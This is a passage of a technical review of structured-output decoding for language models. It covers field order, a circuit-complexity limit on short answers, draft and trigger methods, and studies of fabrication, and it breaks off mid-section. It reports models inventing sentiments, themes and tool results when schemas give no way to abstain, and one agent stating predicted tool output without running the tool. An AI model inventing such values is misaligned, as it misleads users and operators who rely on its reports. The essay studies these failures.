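Their schema has only an answer field. Once the text reads `{"answer": "`, the next token has to be the solution, so the model must do all three steps while computing a single token. It wrote 27, the result of the first step, which it had given a probability of 0.46. It spread much of the remaining probability over other numbers, including 28, the result of the second step.

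Adding a reasoning field after the answer doesn't help. The model still has no written steps to draw on when it chooses the number, so it may well write 27 again. The reasoning that follows might reach 14 and contradict the answer, or it might contain a mistake that supports 27. The program reads 27 in both cases, because the model can't change its answer after writing it.

With the fields reversed, the model might write `{"reasoning": "2x - 1 = 27, so 2x = 28, so x = 14", "answer": "14"}`. The model now needs only a small step for each token, and it can fill in the answer field by copying a number. When Reddy and colleagues gave the model a free-form solution to read first, it put almost all of its probability on 14.

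### How much field order matters

Several developers have measured this effect by swapping two fields and changing little else. Singh, in *Order of fields in Structured output can hurt LLMs output*, tested OpenAI models on the three reasoning tasks that Tam and colleagues used. Castillo (2024), in *Structured outputs: don't put the cart before the horse*, used reasoning puzzles from the LiveBench benchmark. *Does Field Ordering Affect Model Performance?* used an image task, naming the style of a painting.

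| Task | Model | Reasoning first | Answer first | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | GPT-4o mini | 94.2% | 31.8% | Singh |
| Last Letter | GPT-4o mini | 90.0% | 2.7% | Singh |
| Shuffled Objects | GPT-4o mini | 79.7% | 14.2% | Singh |
| GSM8K | GPT-4o | 95.8% | 53.8% | Singh |
| LiveBench puzzles | GPT-4o | 46.7% | 33.3% | Castillo |
| Painting style | GPT-4o | 51.0% | 49.6% | *Does Field Ordering Affect Model Performance?* |
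| Painting style | GPT-4.1 | 50.4% | 52.3% | *Does Field Ordering Affect Model Performance?* |

On arithmetic and symbol puzzles, the order of the reasoning and answer fields matters more than almost any other choice of format. The order makes no consistent difference when models classify painting styles, probably because written steps add little to recognizing a style. Extended thinking should make the order matter much less, but none of the models tested used it.

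A developer can put the answer before the reasoning without meaning to. In *The good, the bad, and the ugly of Gemini's structured outputs* (2024), Castillo describes double-digit drops in performance when Gemini 1.5 Flash answered under an enforced schema. Google's Python library was sorting the fields alphabetically, which put "answer" before "reasoning". Castillo confirmed the sorting with 100 randomly generated schemas, then renamed the answer field "solution" so that it would sort last.

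With that change and better prompts, Gemini scored 93.0% on GSM8K and 81.3% on Last Letter, compared with 47.8% and 0.7% in Tam and colleagues' JSON-mode tests. Field order is therefore a more likely cause of those low scores than blocked tokens. It doesn't explain everything, since Gemini still scored lower on Shuffled Objects with the schema (86.2%) than in prose (97.2%). According to Google's *Improving Structured Outputs in the Gemini API*, the API now keeps the developer's field order for Gemini 2.5 and later models.

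*Thinking Out of Order* (Yu, Fu and colleagues, 2026) helps explain why order matters by comparing Qwen2.5 7B, which writes from left to right, with LLaDA 8B, a masked diffusion model. A masked diffusion model starts with a row of blanks and fills them in over many rounds, settling the tokens it is most confident about first, wherever they are in the text. It can therefore work out the reasoning before the answer even when the answer comes first on the page. When asked for the answer first, Qwen lost up to 67% of its accuracy, while LLaDA lost at most 14%. In that order, LLaDA scored about 55% on GSM8K and Qwen about 23%.

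Yu and colleagues also tracked when LLaDA settled its answers to problems of increasing difficulty, giving it 256 rounds to fill in the blanks. It settled the answer to a simple sum after about 10 rounds and to a nested calculation after about 203. When they made it fill the blanks from left to right, it settled even the hard answers after about 13. The layout was the same, so the damage seems to come from committing to an answer early rather than from the layout. Training also matters, since Dream 7B, a diffusion model built from the weights of a left-to-right model, lost 46% of its accuracy on GSM8K.

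Putting the answer first also makes the reasoning field less useful to a reader, because text written after the answer can't have produced it. *Order Matters in Hallucination* (2024) proposes asking each question twice, once with the answer first and once with the reasoning first, and treating a disagreement as a sign that at least one of the answers is wrong.

### A theorem about short answers

*CRANE* (Banerjee, Suresh and colleagues, 2025) proves a limit on what a model can compute when a grammar leaves it no room to write intermediate steps. The proof compares the model to a circuit, a fixed network of simple gates that turns input bits into output bits. One kind of gate, the threshold gate, counts how many of its inputs are 1 and compares the count with a fixed number. A circuit's depth is the number of gates in the longest chain from input to output.

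TC0 is the class of problems that threshold circuits can solve when their depth stays the same however long the input gets, and the number of gates grows no faster than some fixed power of the input's length. Such a circuit can do a great deal of work in parallel, but only a fixed number of steps in sequence. The proof has four steps:

1. A model with a fixed number of layers computes each token in a fixed number of stages. Earlier work by Merrill and Sabharwal showed that a threshold circuit of constant depth, C, can do the same computation, under an assumption about how precisely the model stores numbers.
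2. A mask multiplies the result by a list of ones and zeros. This doesn't make the depth grow with the input.
3. If the grammar allows only a finite set of answers, the longest of them has some fixed number of tokens, N.
4. Stacking one circuit per token gives a depth of at most N × C, which still doesn't depend on the length of the input.

Any problem the model can solve under such a grammar is therefore in TC0. A grammar might permit only 1 or 0 as the answer to whether a route exists between two points in a network of one-way streets. This route problem is among the hardest in a class called NL. Complexity theorists widely believe that some problems in NL are outside TC0. If they are right, no model with a fixed number of layers can solve the route problem in one token for networks of every size.

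The limit disappears if the grammar allows a string of reasoning before the answer, because the number of steps can then grow with the problem. Banerjee and colleagues show that for any Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer, some language model can write one token for each step the machine takes, then the machine's output. The mask can stay on throughout because the grammar also accepts the reasoning.

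The theorem is narrower than its usual summary, that constrained decoding reduces a model's ability to reason. It covers only grammars with a finite set of answers, so it doesn't apply to a JSON schema that has a free-text field with no length limit. It describes how difficulty grows with problem size, so a model may still be able to solve a small street-map problem in one token. The second half of the theorem shows that a suitable model exists, but not that ordinary training produces one.

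The limit would also apply to a model that chose to reply with a bare 1 or 0 without any mask, so it does not depend on blocking tokens. The theorem therefore supports the view that models need room to reason, but not the claim that a mask distorts reasoning when a model has room for it.

### Switching the mask on and off

Banerjee and colleagues built a decoding method on this idea, also called CRANE. The prompt includes examples and an instruction to put every formula between two delimiters, `<<` and `>>`. The model starts without a mask. When it writes `<<`, the software turns on a mask that allows only tokens that fit the grammar for formulas, and the mask stays on until the model writes `>>`. The mask can switch on several times in one response, since models also write formulas in the middle of their reasoning.

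They tested it on GSM-Symbolic, a set of school word problems with variables in place of names and numbers. Each answer is a formula, and a solver checks whether it is equivalent to the correct one. The table gives accuracy for six of the nine models.

| Model | No reasoning, no mask | No reasoning, mask | Reasoning, no mask | CRANE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 21% | 22% | 26% | 31% |
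| Qwen2.5 Math 7B | 27% | 29% | 29% | 38% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 21% | 26% | 30% | 33% |
| DeepSeek R1 Distill Llama 8B | 12% | 13% | 21% | 31% |
| Qwen2.5 Coder 14B | 42% | 42% | 42% | 45% |
| QwQ 32B | 37% | 38% | 43% | 46% |

The first two columns show the mask's effect most directly. When the model wasn't going to reason anyway, the mask changed accuracy by between −1 and +5 points across all nine models. QwQ's five-point difference between the second and third columns comes from the missing reasoning, not the mask.

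CRANE beat unmasked reasoning by 2 to 10 points of accuracy. Some of this gain comes from repaired syntax. For Qwen2.5 Math 7B, the share of formulas that software could read rose from 82% to 94% while accuracy rose by 9 points. For the DeepSeek model, that share rose by only 5 points while accuracy rose by 10, so syntax can't account for the whole gain. The mask also blocked variables that didn't appear in the question, which may explain some of the rest.

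Constrained decoding did better on FOLIO, the set of logic problems that a solver checks. Llama 3.1 8B scored 32.0% with unmasked reasoning, 39.4% with an ordinary mask and 46.3% with CRANE. The ordinary grammar allowed comments between the formulas, so the model could reason in them even with the mask on.

CRANE weakens the mask's guarantee of valid output, because the mask starts only if the model writes the opening delimiter. On GSM-Symbolic, between 88% and 100% of CRANE's formulas were valid, which for most models was lower than with the ordinary mask.

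### Waiting for a trigger

Nguyen, Silva and colleagues described a simpler version in *Thinking Before Constraining* (January 2026), published before their proof about masks. The model reasons freely until it writes a trigger token, such as an opening brace or the end-of-text token. The software then turns on a mask for a JSON object with a single field, `final_answer`, and stops when the object is complete. If the end-of-text token is one of the triggers, a model that tries to finish in prose gets a JSON object added to its response. This adds 10 to 20 tokens and takes roughly a second.

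Nguyen and colleagues compared this with the two-pass results that Tam and colleagues had published, in which Claude 3 Haiku extracted the answers. The largest gain was 27 points, for Gemma 2 9B on the diagnosis task, where accuracy rose from 22.9% with two passes to 50.1% with the trigger method. That gain is weak evidence about reasoning, because Nguyen and colleagues found that Claude sometimes put a conversational phrase before the diagnosis, which made a correct answer fail the exact comparison. Llama 3 8B, for example, officially scored 12% on the task, although 49.1% of Claude's extractions contained the right diagnosis. On the three reasoning tasks, the changes ranged from a one-point loss to a 12-point gain.

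The trigger can also fire too early. A small model may write an opening brace in the middle of a calculation, and the mask then forces it to answer immediately. On GSM8K, Qwen3 1.7B scored 73.8% when a larger model converted its finished prose and 59.0% with the trigger method. A prompt that showed the JSON object lowered the score further, to 52.8%, presumably because it encouraged the model to write braces. The responses were also shorter on average than the plain prose, when they should have been slightly longer. Nguyen and colleagues suggest using the end marker as the only trigger when accuracy matters most. The mask then can't interrupt the reasoning, but generation also needs a token limit in case the model never stops writing.

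### Drafting without a mask

CRANE and the trigger method produce some free text before the JSON, which a forced function call or a strict schema doesn't allow. Reddy and colleagues' method, draft-conditioned constrained decoding, works in those settings because it uses two calls. In the first, the model writes a free-form draft. In the second, it receives the question and the draft and writes the JSON with the mask on from the first token, which guarantees that the output follows the required format.

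Reddy and colleagues attribute its success to an increase in Z, the share of probability on legal tokens. They measure the distortion from a mask by adding up log(1/Z) over the steps of an answer. A model that would usually begin with "The answer is" may give an opening brace a probability of only 0.01, which adds 4.6 to the total (using natural logarithms). After reading a draft, it might give the brace 0.9, which adds only 0.1. In their tests on MATH-500, average Z rose from 0.46 to 0.82 for Llama 3.2 1B and from 0.79 to 0.87 for Qwen2.5 14B.

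But a low Z at the opening brace can't by itself favor one answer over another. Every valid answer starts with the same brace, so masking the other tokens there doesn't change the relative odds of those answers. In the equation example, every token before the number is fixed, so masking gives the same distribution as letting the model write freely and discarding invalid outputs. The model favored 27 because it had no intermediate steps to draw on, and the draft supplied them.

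The best-known result is for Llama 3.2 1B on GSM8K, where the share of answers that were both right and valid rose from 15.2% with an ordinary mask to 39.0% with a draft. Larger models gained less. Qwen2.5 14B, for example, rose from 86.4% to 95.2%. A lack of space to reason can't explain these gains, because the ordinary schema already had a list of steps before the answer. The models solved more problems when they reasoned in free text than when they reasoned inside a JSON list.

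Reddy and colleagues attribute this to the mask, and tested the claim on MATH-500 by separating the request for JSON from its enforcement. The table below also gives their scores for usable answers, meaning correct answers in valid JSON.

| Model | Prose, right | JSON requested, right | JSON requested, usable | JSON enforced, usable | Draft, then JSON enforced, usable |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 24.6% | 20.6% | 6.4% | 6.0% | 19.8% |
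| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 45.6% | 41.4% | 15.0% | 15.0% | 38.2% |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 54.2% | 50.3% | 30.0% | 33.4% | 46.8% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 71.4% | 71.2% | 40.4% | 43.6% | 52.8% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 39.2% | 38.0% | 27.0% | 28.6% | 35.0% |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 76.0% | 70.8% | 47.0% | 47.6% | 58.6% |

Asking for JSON lowered scores by at most 5.2 points, and enforcing it lowered them by another 9 to 28. Lee and colleagues found the opposite on the same benchmark, where the request lowered scores more than enforcement did. The third column of scores partly explains the difference. When models were only asked for JSON, many of their right answers were in broken JSON, and for every model the additional loss under enforcement is close to the number of such answers. If the prompts were the same, enforcement preserved the usable answers but replaced nearly all the right answers in broken JSON with wrong answers in valid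 JSON. As in Ray's tests, the loss from enforcement almost disappears when only usable answers count.

Part of the benefit of drafting comes from generating more tokens. When Reddy and colleagues gave both methods the same total number of tokens on MATH-500, the 1.5B model's gain shrank from 23 points to 3.4, although a draft limited to 300 tokens may often have stopped before the answer. The 1B model still gained 9.4 points. The extra time was only about 13% for the 7B model when it processed questions in batches. The second call can use a smaller model. With a 7B model drafting and a 1.5B model converting the draft to the required format, accuracy on GSM8K was about 91%, higher than the 14B model reached alone under constrained decoding.

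### What conversion loses

The method's weak point is that conversion can turn a correct draft into a wrong final answer. In the last table, Qwen2.5 7B got 71.4% of the problems right in its drafts but only 52.8% after conversion. Reddy and colleagues measured this loss directly for four models. Between 73% and 84% of correct drafts led to a correct final answer, so conversion made roughly one in five wrong. It corrected at most 3.3% of wrong drafts.

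They don't break these failures down by cause. The second call had to write out the steps again as well as the answer, which gave the model another chance to make a mistake. Some of the losses may also be scoring errors, since one mathematical answer can take several forms. The draft seems to matter too. When a 1.5B model trained for reasoning wrote the drafts and Qwen2.5 1.5B converted them, accuracy fell only from 63.2% to 62.6%, whereas the same Qwen model had spoiled 21.5% of its own correct drafts when converting them. Drafts that end with a clearly marked answer may be easier to copy.

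In another version of that experiment, the reasoning model thought freely and then wrote its own answer under a mask. It scored 51.2%, 12 points below its unformatted answers. Lee and colleagues found a gap of about one point when Qwen3 32B formatted its answers after thinking, so a small model's result isn't a reliable basis for predicting how larger ones will perform.

Nguyen and colleagues give two GSM8K examples in which converting the reasoning to JSON changed the answer. In one, the reasoning ends with "$52,500" and the JSON contains 52. The mask may have caused this, since a pattern for plain numbers would block the comma. In the other, the reasoning ends with 0 and the JSON contains 30. Both answers were already wrong before conversion, so the changes wouldn't show up in accuracy scores. Nguyen and colleagues didn't have the staff to count how often this happens.

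A converter can also silently improve the draft, as Kurt found when Claude extracted Llama 3's answers on the Last Letter task. Nguyen and colleagues found that the raw responses contained the correct string 46.8% of the time but scored 70.1% after Claude's extraction, a difference of 23 points.

Conversion could also drop qualifications. If a draft ends, "Pneumonia is most likely, but bronchitis would also fit," a schema with one field for the diagnosis reduces this to "pneumonia", and a benchmark would count the conversion as perfect. None of these studies measured how often a qualification in the draft is missing from the formatted answer. They scored the final answer against a reference that had no qualifications.

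The closest evidence is Reddy and colleagues' test of short summaries, in which a language model judged quality, coverage and faithfulness. In about 80% of comparisons, the judge preferred summaries shortened from a draft to summaries written directly under the length limit. But it compared the summaries only with each other, not with the draft. The instructions for shortening the draft prioritized core claims, key points and critical numbers, and didn't mention uncertainty.

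Researchers could measure the loss fairly simply by marking every qualification in a set of drafts, converting each draft with and without a field for caveats, and counting the qualifications that remain. The conversions without the field would show how many qualifications are lost under a typical schema, and those with it would show how many the model omits even when it has a place for them.

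## Invented answers when a form has no place for "I don't know"

When the input doesn't contain the answer, a model that has to fill in a required field may have nothing honest to put there. *PhantomFill* (Usman, 2026) tested thirteen models in this situation. One of them, GPT-5.5, almost never invented an answer in prose but always invented one when the schema offered no way to abstain.

### One question in three formats

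Usman created forty social media posts on topics such as health claims, city policy and personal finance. Each came with engagement counts, for example 12,400 likes and 870 replies, but not the text of any reply. The model had to describe how people were reacting. Usman treats any concrete claim about what people said, thought or felt as a fabrication, because the model saw none of the replies.

Each model got the same posts and the same question in three formats. The first was two to four sentences of prose. The second was a JSON schema that let the model decline to fill in any field, using `insufficient_evidence` in closed lists and `null` for strings and arrays. The third was a JSON schema without those options, and it required a sentiment from a closed list, a minimum number of themes and a representative quote. The prompt asked for the JSON, but nothing enforced it.

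Usman proposes two metrics. The coerced fabrication rate is the share of replies in the third format that give concrete values for fields the input can't answer. The escape utilization rate is one minus the fabrication rate in the second format. A short program can compute both by checking each field against the list of escape values. A language model had to judge the prose answers, and a second judge agreed with it 93% of the time.

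The table shows the share of replies that contained a fabrication. The first four models are proprietary and the other nine are open-weight. Within each group, models are sorted by their fabrication rate in prose, from lowest to highest. Each figure comes from 40 trials, except the two JSON figures for Opus 4.8, which come from 53.

| Model | Prose | JSON with escape values | JSON with required fields |
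|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0% | 9% | 13% (refused 39 of 53) |
| GPT-5.5 | 2% | 0% | 100% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 55% | 58% | 0% (refused 40 of 40) |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 98% | 90% | 90% |
| Gemma 4 e4B | 65% | 92% | 100% |
| Mistral 7B | 82% | 100% | 100% |
| Gemma 4 26B | 88% | 60% | 100% |
| Phi-4 14B | 92% | 98% | 100% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 95% | 100% | 100% |
| Qwen3.5 0.8B | 98% | 100% | 100% |
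| Llama 3.2 3B | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Qwen3.5 2B | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 100% | 100% | 100% |

With required fields, GPT-5.5 reported that opinion was "mixed" and listed three themes from replies it had never seen. Its rate of invented answers rose from 0% to 100% when the escape values were removed from the JSON format, so JSON itself wasn't the problem for this model. Chance can't explain a change this large, even with 40 trials per format. The comparison between the two JSON formats is the more reliable one because the same program scored both.

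### How far the result reaches

No other model shows the effect as clearly as GPT-5.5. Eight of the nine open-weight models already fabricated in more than 80% of their prose answers, so required fields could not raise their rates much. Sonnet 4.6 fabricated slightly less with required fields than in prose. Haiku 4.5 fabricated in more than half of its prose answers and in none of its replies to the strictest schema. Usman's claim that the form itself causes hallucination fits GPT-5.5 well and Gemma 4 e4B fairly well, but most of the other models fabricated answers whatever the format.

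Usman also writes that all nine open-weight models ignored the escape values, but Gemma 4 26B is an exception. It avoided fabrication in 40% of trials when it had escape values and in 12% when it answered in prose.

The word "fabrication" fits a list of themes in replies the model never saw, since the model had no basis for it. The word fits less well when the model answers "positive" for a post with twelve thousand likes, which is a poor inference from weak evidence that people approve of the post.

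A single author designed the test, built the items and ran the models, using only English. As of early December 2026, nobody seems to have published a replication or results for newer models such as GPT-5.6 and Claude Opus 5.5. A thread on OpenAI's developer forum, *Structured output generating meaningless data*, offers anecdotal support. A developer gave GPT-5.2 an invoice schema and empty input, told it to leave fields at their defaults, and got back invented values, but then couldn't reproduce this through the API.

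Usman tested the four frontier models through their makers' command-line coding tools, which may add their own instructions. Usman argues that such instructions could only have made the effect look smaller. That seems too confident, because instructions in a tool built to finish tasks might also lead a model to fill in every field.

The software around a model can cause fabrications by itself. *Measuring What Tool-Using LLM Agents Actually Do* (2026) examined 469 failed runs in which proprietary models never ran a tool. In 462 of them, the model had written a tool call and a final answer in a single output. The software accepted the final answer and ended the run before the tool could start, so the answer stated the result the model had predicted. Qwen2.5 14B called tools in 61% of runs with this software and in 93.5% with native function calling. Usman's percentages likewise reflect both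 the model and the tool that ran it.

### Closed lists and free text

Usman's second set of inputs was twenty customer support tickets. Each listed details such as the length of the call, the priority and the number of earlier contacts, but the body contained only a note that nobody had transcribed the call. The schema required the customer's sentiment from a closed list, an array of main complaints and a representative quote.

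GPT-5.5 repeated its pattern exactly, with fabrications in 0% of prose answers, 0% of answers with escape values and 100% of answers with required fields. The separate counts for each field are more informative:

- It invented a sentiment in 20 of 20 tickets, such as "frustrated" for a high-priority ticket with three earlier contacts.
- It invented complaints in 3 of 20.
- It never invented a quote. It used the field to write that no quote was available.

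These counts contradict the *PhantomFill* abstract's description of GPT-5.5 as quoting "customers it never heard". In the 100% figure, a reply with one invented value and two honest disclaimers counts the same as one that is entirely invented.

Usman's explanation is that a model can write a disclaimer in a string field but not in a closed list. A developer could therefore find the riskiest fields automatically by searching schemas for required closed lists with no option such as "unknown".

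Some of the providers' rules and tools make such fields common. OpenAI's strict schemas require every field, so a model can't leave one out. Anthropic's helper software for Java marks every field as required even if the developer labeled it optional. When developers make optional fields required to simplify a schema, Anthropic suggests having Claude fill in a reasonable default. A program that reads the result can't tell that default from something Claude found in the input. However, adding an escape value to a closed list of strings doesn't count toward Anthropic's limit of 16 fields that accept more than one type of value, because the escape value is also a string.

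None of the three Claude models fabricated anything on the tickets, in any format. Sonnet 4.6 had invented a crowd's reaction in 90% of trials with required fields, yet it refused to fill in any of the twenty tickets. When Usman supplied the missing transcripts, all four frontier models filled in every field correctly, so general caution doesn't explain the refusals. Usman suggests that safety training teaches models to treat inventing one person's words as worse than summarizing a crowd's reaction. The request for a verbatim quote may also have made the missing evidence more obvious. Removing the quote field from the ticket schema would show how much that request contributed.

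Usman also tried instructing models not to infer sentiment and to say when they had no reaction data. In an earlier version of the task, this cut fabrication in prose from 39% to 4%. With required fields, it changed nothing for GPT-5.5, Llama 3.1 8B or the two Gemma models. Opus avoided fabrication, as before. Phi-4's fabrication rate fell from 100% to 0% because it wrote `null` in every field, which the schema didn't permit. With ten trials per model, only effects this large are meaningful. The instruction and the schema also contradicted each other, so the test shows which one a model follows, not how well the instruction works when the schema allows the model to obey it.

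### Refusing by breaking the schema

Haiku avoided fabricating by explaining in prose why it couldn't fill in the fields honestly. Opus did the same in 39 of its 53 trials on the posts, fabricated in seven, and appears to have replied honestly in JSON in the other seven. Usman takes this as evidence that resistance comes from training rather than size, because the smallest and largest of the three Claude models refused while the middle one, Sonnet, complied. That is plausible, but comparing three models whose training differs in unknown ways isn't enough to establish it.

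A program that expects JSON fails when Haiku returns an explanation instead, a problem Usman calls the refusal tax. Of the combinations of model and JSON format tested on the posts, only GPT-5.5 with escape values produced neither fabrications nor broken output.

Programs often handle broken output by retrying after a crash, which could undo the benefit of the honest refusals because the program would discard them as errors. Opus fabricated answers in about 13% of its attempts at the strictest schema. If a program retried until a reply fitted the schema, and each attempt were independent, it would have an invented answer for about half of the posts after five attempts.

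Haiku was also able to refuse only because nothing enforced the schema. Constrained decoding would have blocked the first word of its explanation, and Anthropic's override for safety refusals may not cover abstention. Usman tested enforcement only on open-weight models, so Haiku's 0% doesn't show what it would do under constrained decoding.

On the tickets, Opus refused in a better way, by returning valid JSON in its own layout, with a `status` field set to `insufficient_data` and a `reason` field. Software can detect such a reply and pass the reason on, and Usman proposes training models to respond this way.

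Developers can already write the refusal into the schema, so that a field called `result` holds either the requested data or an object such as `{"status": "insufficient_data", "reason": "No transcript of the call"}`. OpenAI allows such a choice inside a field but not at the top level of a schema. Anthropic's API allows at most 16 fields with more than one type. The choice would count as one of them, while making every field nullable would count each field separately. Usman's results don't show how often models would choose the refusal option, since Opus came up with its own version unprompted.

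### Escape values under enforcement

The third format could have measured only how willing a model was to follow a request, so Usman repeated the test on the posts with constrained decoding, which makes a prose refusal impossible. One enforced schema had no value for "I don't know" in its closed lists. The other allowed `insufficient_evidence` in the lists for sentiment and controversy, and `null` for the themes and the representative reaction.

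The study covered only five models, all open-weight. The key fields in the table are sentiment, themes and representative reaction, which Usman uses to decide whether a reply counts as a fabrication.

| Model | Fabrication in prose | Enforced, no escape | Enforced, with escape | Replies using the escape on a key field | Replies using it on controversy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 100% | 100% | 100% | 0 of 40 | 0 of 40 |
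| Mistral 7B | 82% | 100% | 100% | 0 of 40 | 0 of 40 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 100% | 98% | 100% | 0 of 40 | 9 of 40 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 95% | 100% | 100% | 0 of 40 | 3 of 40 |
| Phi-4 14B | 92% | 100% | 100% | 0 of 40 | 0 of 40 |

The models used the escape value, `insufficient_evidence`, on a key field in 0 of 200 replies. The mask can't have caused this, because a model that gave that value a higher probability than "positive" would still have done so under the mask.

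Usman infers that the models noticed the escape value and declined to use it wherever it would have meant giving up an answer. A typical reply called the sentiment positive, listed three themes, quoted an invented reaction, and then marked controversy as `insufficient_evidence`. The evidence for this motive is thin. Two of the five models accounted for all twelve uses of the escape value, and each of the five had also fabricated in at least 82% of its prose answers, where abstaining was easy. A simpler possibility is that the models treat such a post as answerable and give the escape value little probability.

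Output counts also don't show how close these models came to abstaining, though the probabilities would. Under greedy decoding, a model that assigns a probability of 0.40 to the escape value and 0.45 to a sentiment would output the sentiment every time.

### Small models that did abstain

Other experiments show that small open-weight models can use an escape value. *Prompt-Based Abstention Fails Under Misleading Context* (Setiawan, 2026) also used constrained decoding. It tested Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B, which were both in Usman's enforced test, and Phi-4-mini, which has 3.8 billion parameters. The models answered factual questions from five passages of text. Every reply had to include the answer, a confidence score, the reasoning and a field called `decision`, set to "answer" or "abstain".

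When none of the passages contained the answer, Llama answered anyway in 3.0% of cases on one set of questions and 3.6% on the other. Qwen did so in 0.0% and 0.6%. The prompt used for these figures told the models to use only the passages and gave no guidance on abstaining. Phi-4-mini answered in 26.7% of cases on one of the sets. After Setiawan added a rule to abstain when the passages didn't contain enough information, no model answered in more than 1% of these cases.

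The same two models went from never abstaining on a key field to almost always abstaining. The tasks differ in several ways, so the cause is uncertain. The answer to who sang a song is plainly present or absent, while a crowd's mood can be inferred. Setiawan's schema also had models decide once whether to abstain on the whole question, whereas Usman's models had to choose an escape value separately in each field.

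Setiawan's models did much worse when a passage was misleading. Setiawan took a passage that contained the right answer, replaced that answer with a plausible wrong one, and placed the altered passage among four unhelpful ones. Even with the rule about abstaining, the models answered 41.6% of these questions on average, and 63% of those answers repeated the planted error. Setiawan counts every such answer as a failure to abstain. That standard is harsh because the prompt told the models to rely on the passages and one passage did contain an answer, so they could abstain correctly only by rejecting the source they had been told to use. An escape value helps when a model can detect that evidence is missing, but it does little when the evidence looks complete and is wrong.

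Telling a model that it may abstain has a strong effect outside JSON too. In *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, Moon (2026) gave open-weight models short factual questions to answer from memory. The prompt included a scoring rule under which a model should abstain if its chance of being right was below 75%. Twelve versions of four models with 3 to 8 billion parameters abstained on 20% of questions on average. When Moon added a line telling them to reply only with an answer or with "I abstain", they abstained on 91%. Without the scoring rule, the line also raised abstention in three models that Usman had tested, from 10% to 53% for Qwen2.5 7B, from 10% to 30% for Mistral 7B and from 6% to 18% for Phi-4.

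However, the models in Moon's main group overused the option. With the added line, they answered fewer than one question in ten, although they got between 35% and 61% right when they had to answer everything. Setiawan's rule also reduced the share of questions answered when the passages contained the answer, from 91.7% to 79.3%, and nearly half of the lost answers had been correct. A developer who adds an escape value should check how often models use it on inputs that contain the answer.

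### Reporting the failure first

Asking a model to report missing evidence before it answers may work better than including "I don't know" among the possible answers. Sethi, Kenzhebayev and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Fabrication After Tool Failure*, mainly on Gemini 2.5 Flash. The model had to use a tool to look up a value, such as an account balance, but the tool always returned something unusable. The main analysis covers 688 requests.

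With an ordinary prompt, 97 replies (14.1%) were dishonest by Sethi and colleagues' definition. Of these, 96 gave a value that the tool's output didn't support, and one gave a false reason for declining. The model never replied dishonestly when the tool reported an error, but 45.3% of its replies were dishonest when the tool reported success with the value blacked out. Sethi and colleagues also count a reply as fabricated if it repeats unreadable output as though it were the answer, so some of these replies probably wouldn't have fooled anyone.

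They then required the model to begin with a line reading either `retrieval_status: OK` or `retrieval_status: FAILED`. The dishonest share fell to 0.87%. Telling the model to check the tool's output, without a named way to report failure, reduced the share only to 6.5%. The status line also lowered the share when Sethi and colleagues added it to the standard prompts of three agent frameworks. With LlamaIndex, for example, the share fell from 13.4% to 3.6%.

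Sethi and colleagues conclude that the main problem was the lack of a way to report failure. Their result supports this, with two reservations. The added instruction also listed kinds of failure to look for, including empty results, blacked-out values and unreadable text. These closely match the failures in the test, so some of the gain may come from the list. The tool also never returned a usable value, so a model that always wrote FAILED would have had a perfect score. Repeating the test with working tools mixed in would show how often the status line makes a model reject good data.

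### Who is at fault

Usman blames the form. The opposing view follows from the proof by Nguyen and colleagues, which assumes that the schema allows the right answer. If the right answer is "there is no evidence" and the schema doesn't allow it, then the schema is faulty, and any value the model returns is a result of that fault.

GPT-5.5's results fit both accounts, because adding escape values eliminated its fabrications. The accounts differ on who should fix the problem. If the schema is at fault, developers can add escape values, although this did little or nothing for most of the open-weight models in the same test. If the model is at fault, its makers can train it to refuse, but that works only when nothing enforces the schema.

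Calling the schema faulty also makes the developer's job sound easier than it is. The ticket schema worked for every ticket with a transcript and failed only when a ticket arrived without one. Developers can rarely predict which inputs will lack which facts, so they would need to allow a value such as "unknown" in almost every field that describes the input. OpenAI advises them to tell the model in the prompt to return empty values or a fixed sentence when the input doesn't suit the task. Under a strict schema, that advice works only if the schema permits those values.

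Missing options can affect safety as well as accuracy. Chen, Wu and colleagues (2026) found in *When Choices Become Risks* that models are less likely to refuse harmful requests when a multiple-choice format has no refusal option, and that adding the option helps several models.

### Is a forced choice a lie?

A student who guesses on a multiple-choice exam isn't lying, because the examiner knows that some answers are guesses. Similarly, a model that picks a value from a closed list isn't necessarily claiming that the value is true. The prompt in *SO-Bench* (2025), a benchmark for extracting structured data from images, includes an explicit rule that if a required value is missing from the image, the model should use the schema's default or, in a closed list, the first entry. If the first entry in a list of moods is "positive", a model that returns it under this rule isn't claiming that anyone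 is in a good mood.

When a decoder restricts a model to a fixed list with no option such as "unknown", the model's choice shows at most which entry it scored as most likely. That is too little to count as an assertion, let alone a lie, but the system as a whole can still mislead people. A manager who sees "mixed" on a dashboard doesn't know that the list had no entry for missing evidence, and will read the word as a finding. The developer who wrote the list had the best chance to prevent this.

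GPT-5.5 had more freedom than this, because Usman asked it only for JSON. It could have refused, as Haiku did, and its other answers suggest that it could tell when replies were missing. But a lie also requires an intent to mislead, and the tickets are evidence against that. GPT-5.5 called a customer frustrated but wrote in the same object that no quote was available, which a model trying to hide the missing call would be unlikely to admit.

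The invented themes on the posts are harder to excuse because GPT-5.5 could have put a disclaimer in the array of strings. But Usman scored only the final JSON, not the reasoning behind it, so the results don't show whether GPT-5.5 knowingly invented the themes or carelessly inferred them from the posts.

The models left the escape values unused, although they could have abstained without breaking any rule. They more likely failed to recognize that evidence was missing than dishonestly hid the gap, since the same five models made similar claims in prose, with no form to fill in.

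A small change to Usman's enforced schema could test this. A field called `reply_text_available`, with the values "yes" and "no", would come before the sentiment field. If the model wrote "yes", it would be mistaken about its input. If it wrote "no" and then used the escape values, its earlier failures would have come from never having to consider first whether the reply text was available. If it wrote "no" and still reported a positive mood with three themes, it would have contradicted its own answer about the text, and the case for calling the report dishonest would be much stronger.

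## Confidence and variety of answers under fixed formats

A mask can make a model look confident about an answer it would almost never have given. Suppose a model reads a contract and has to say whether either party may end it early. Without a mask, it would answer "yes" 2% of the time and "no" 1% of the time, and otherwise say that it can't tell from the text. If the schema allows only "yes" and "no", the software rescales those two probabilities to add up to 100%, and "yes" rises to 67%.

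### How a mask turns doubt into a number

A model that had actually weighed the evidence could produce the same 67%:

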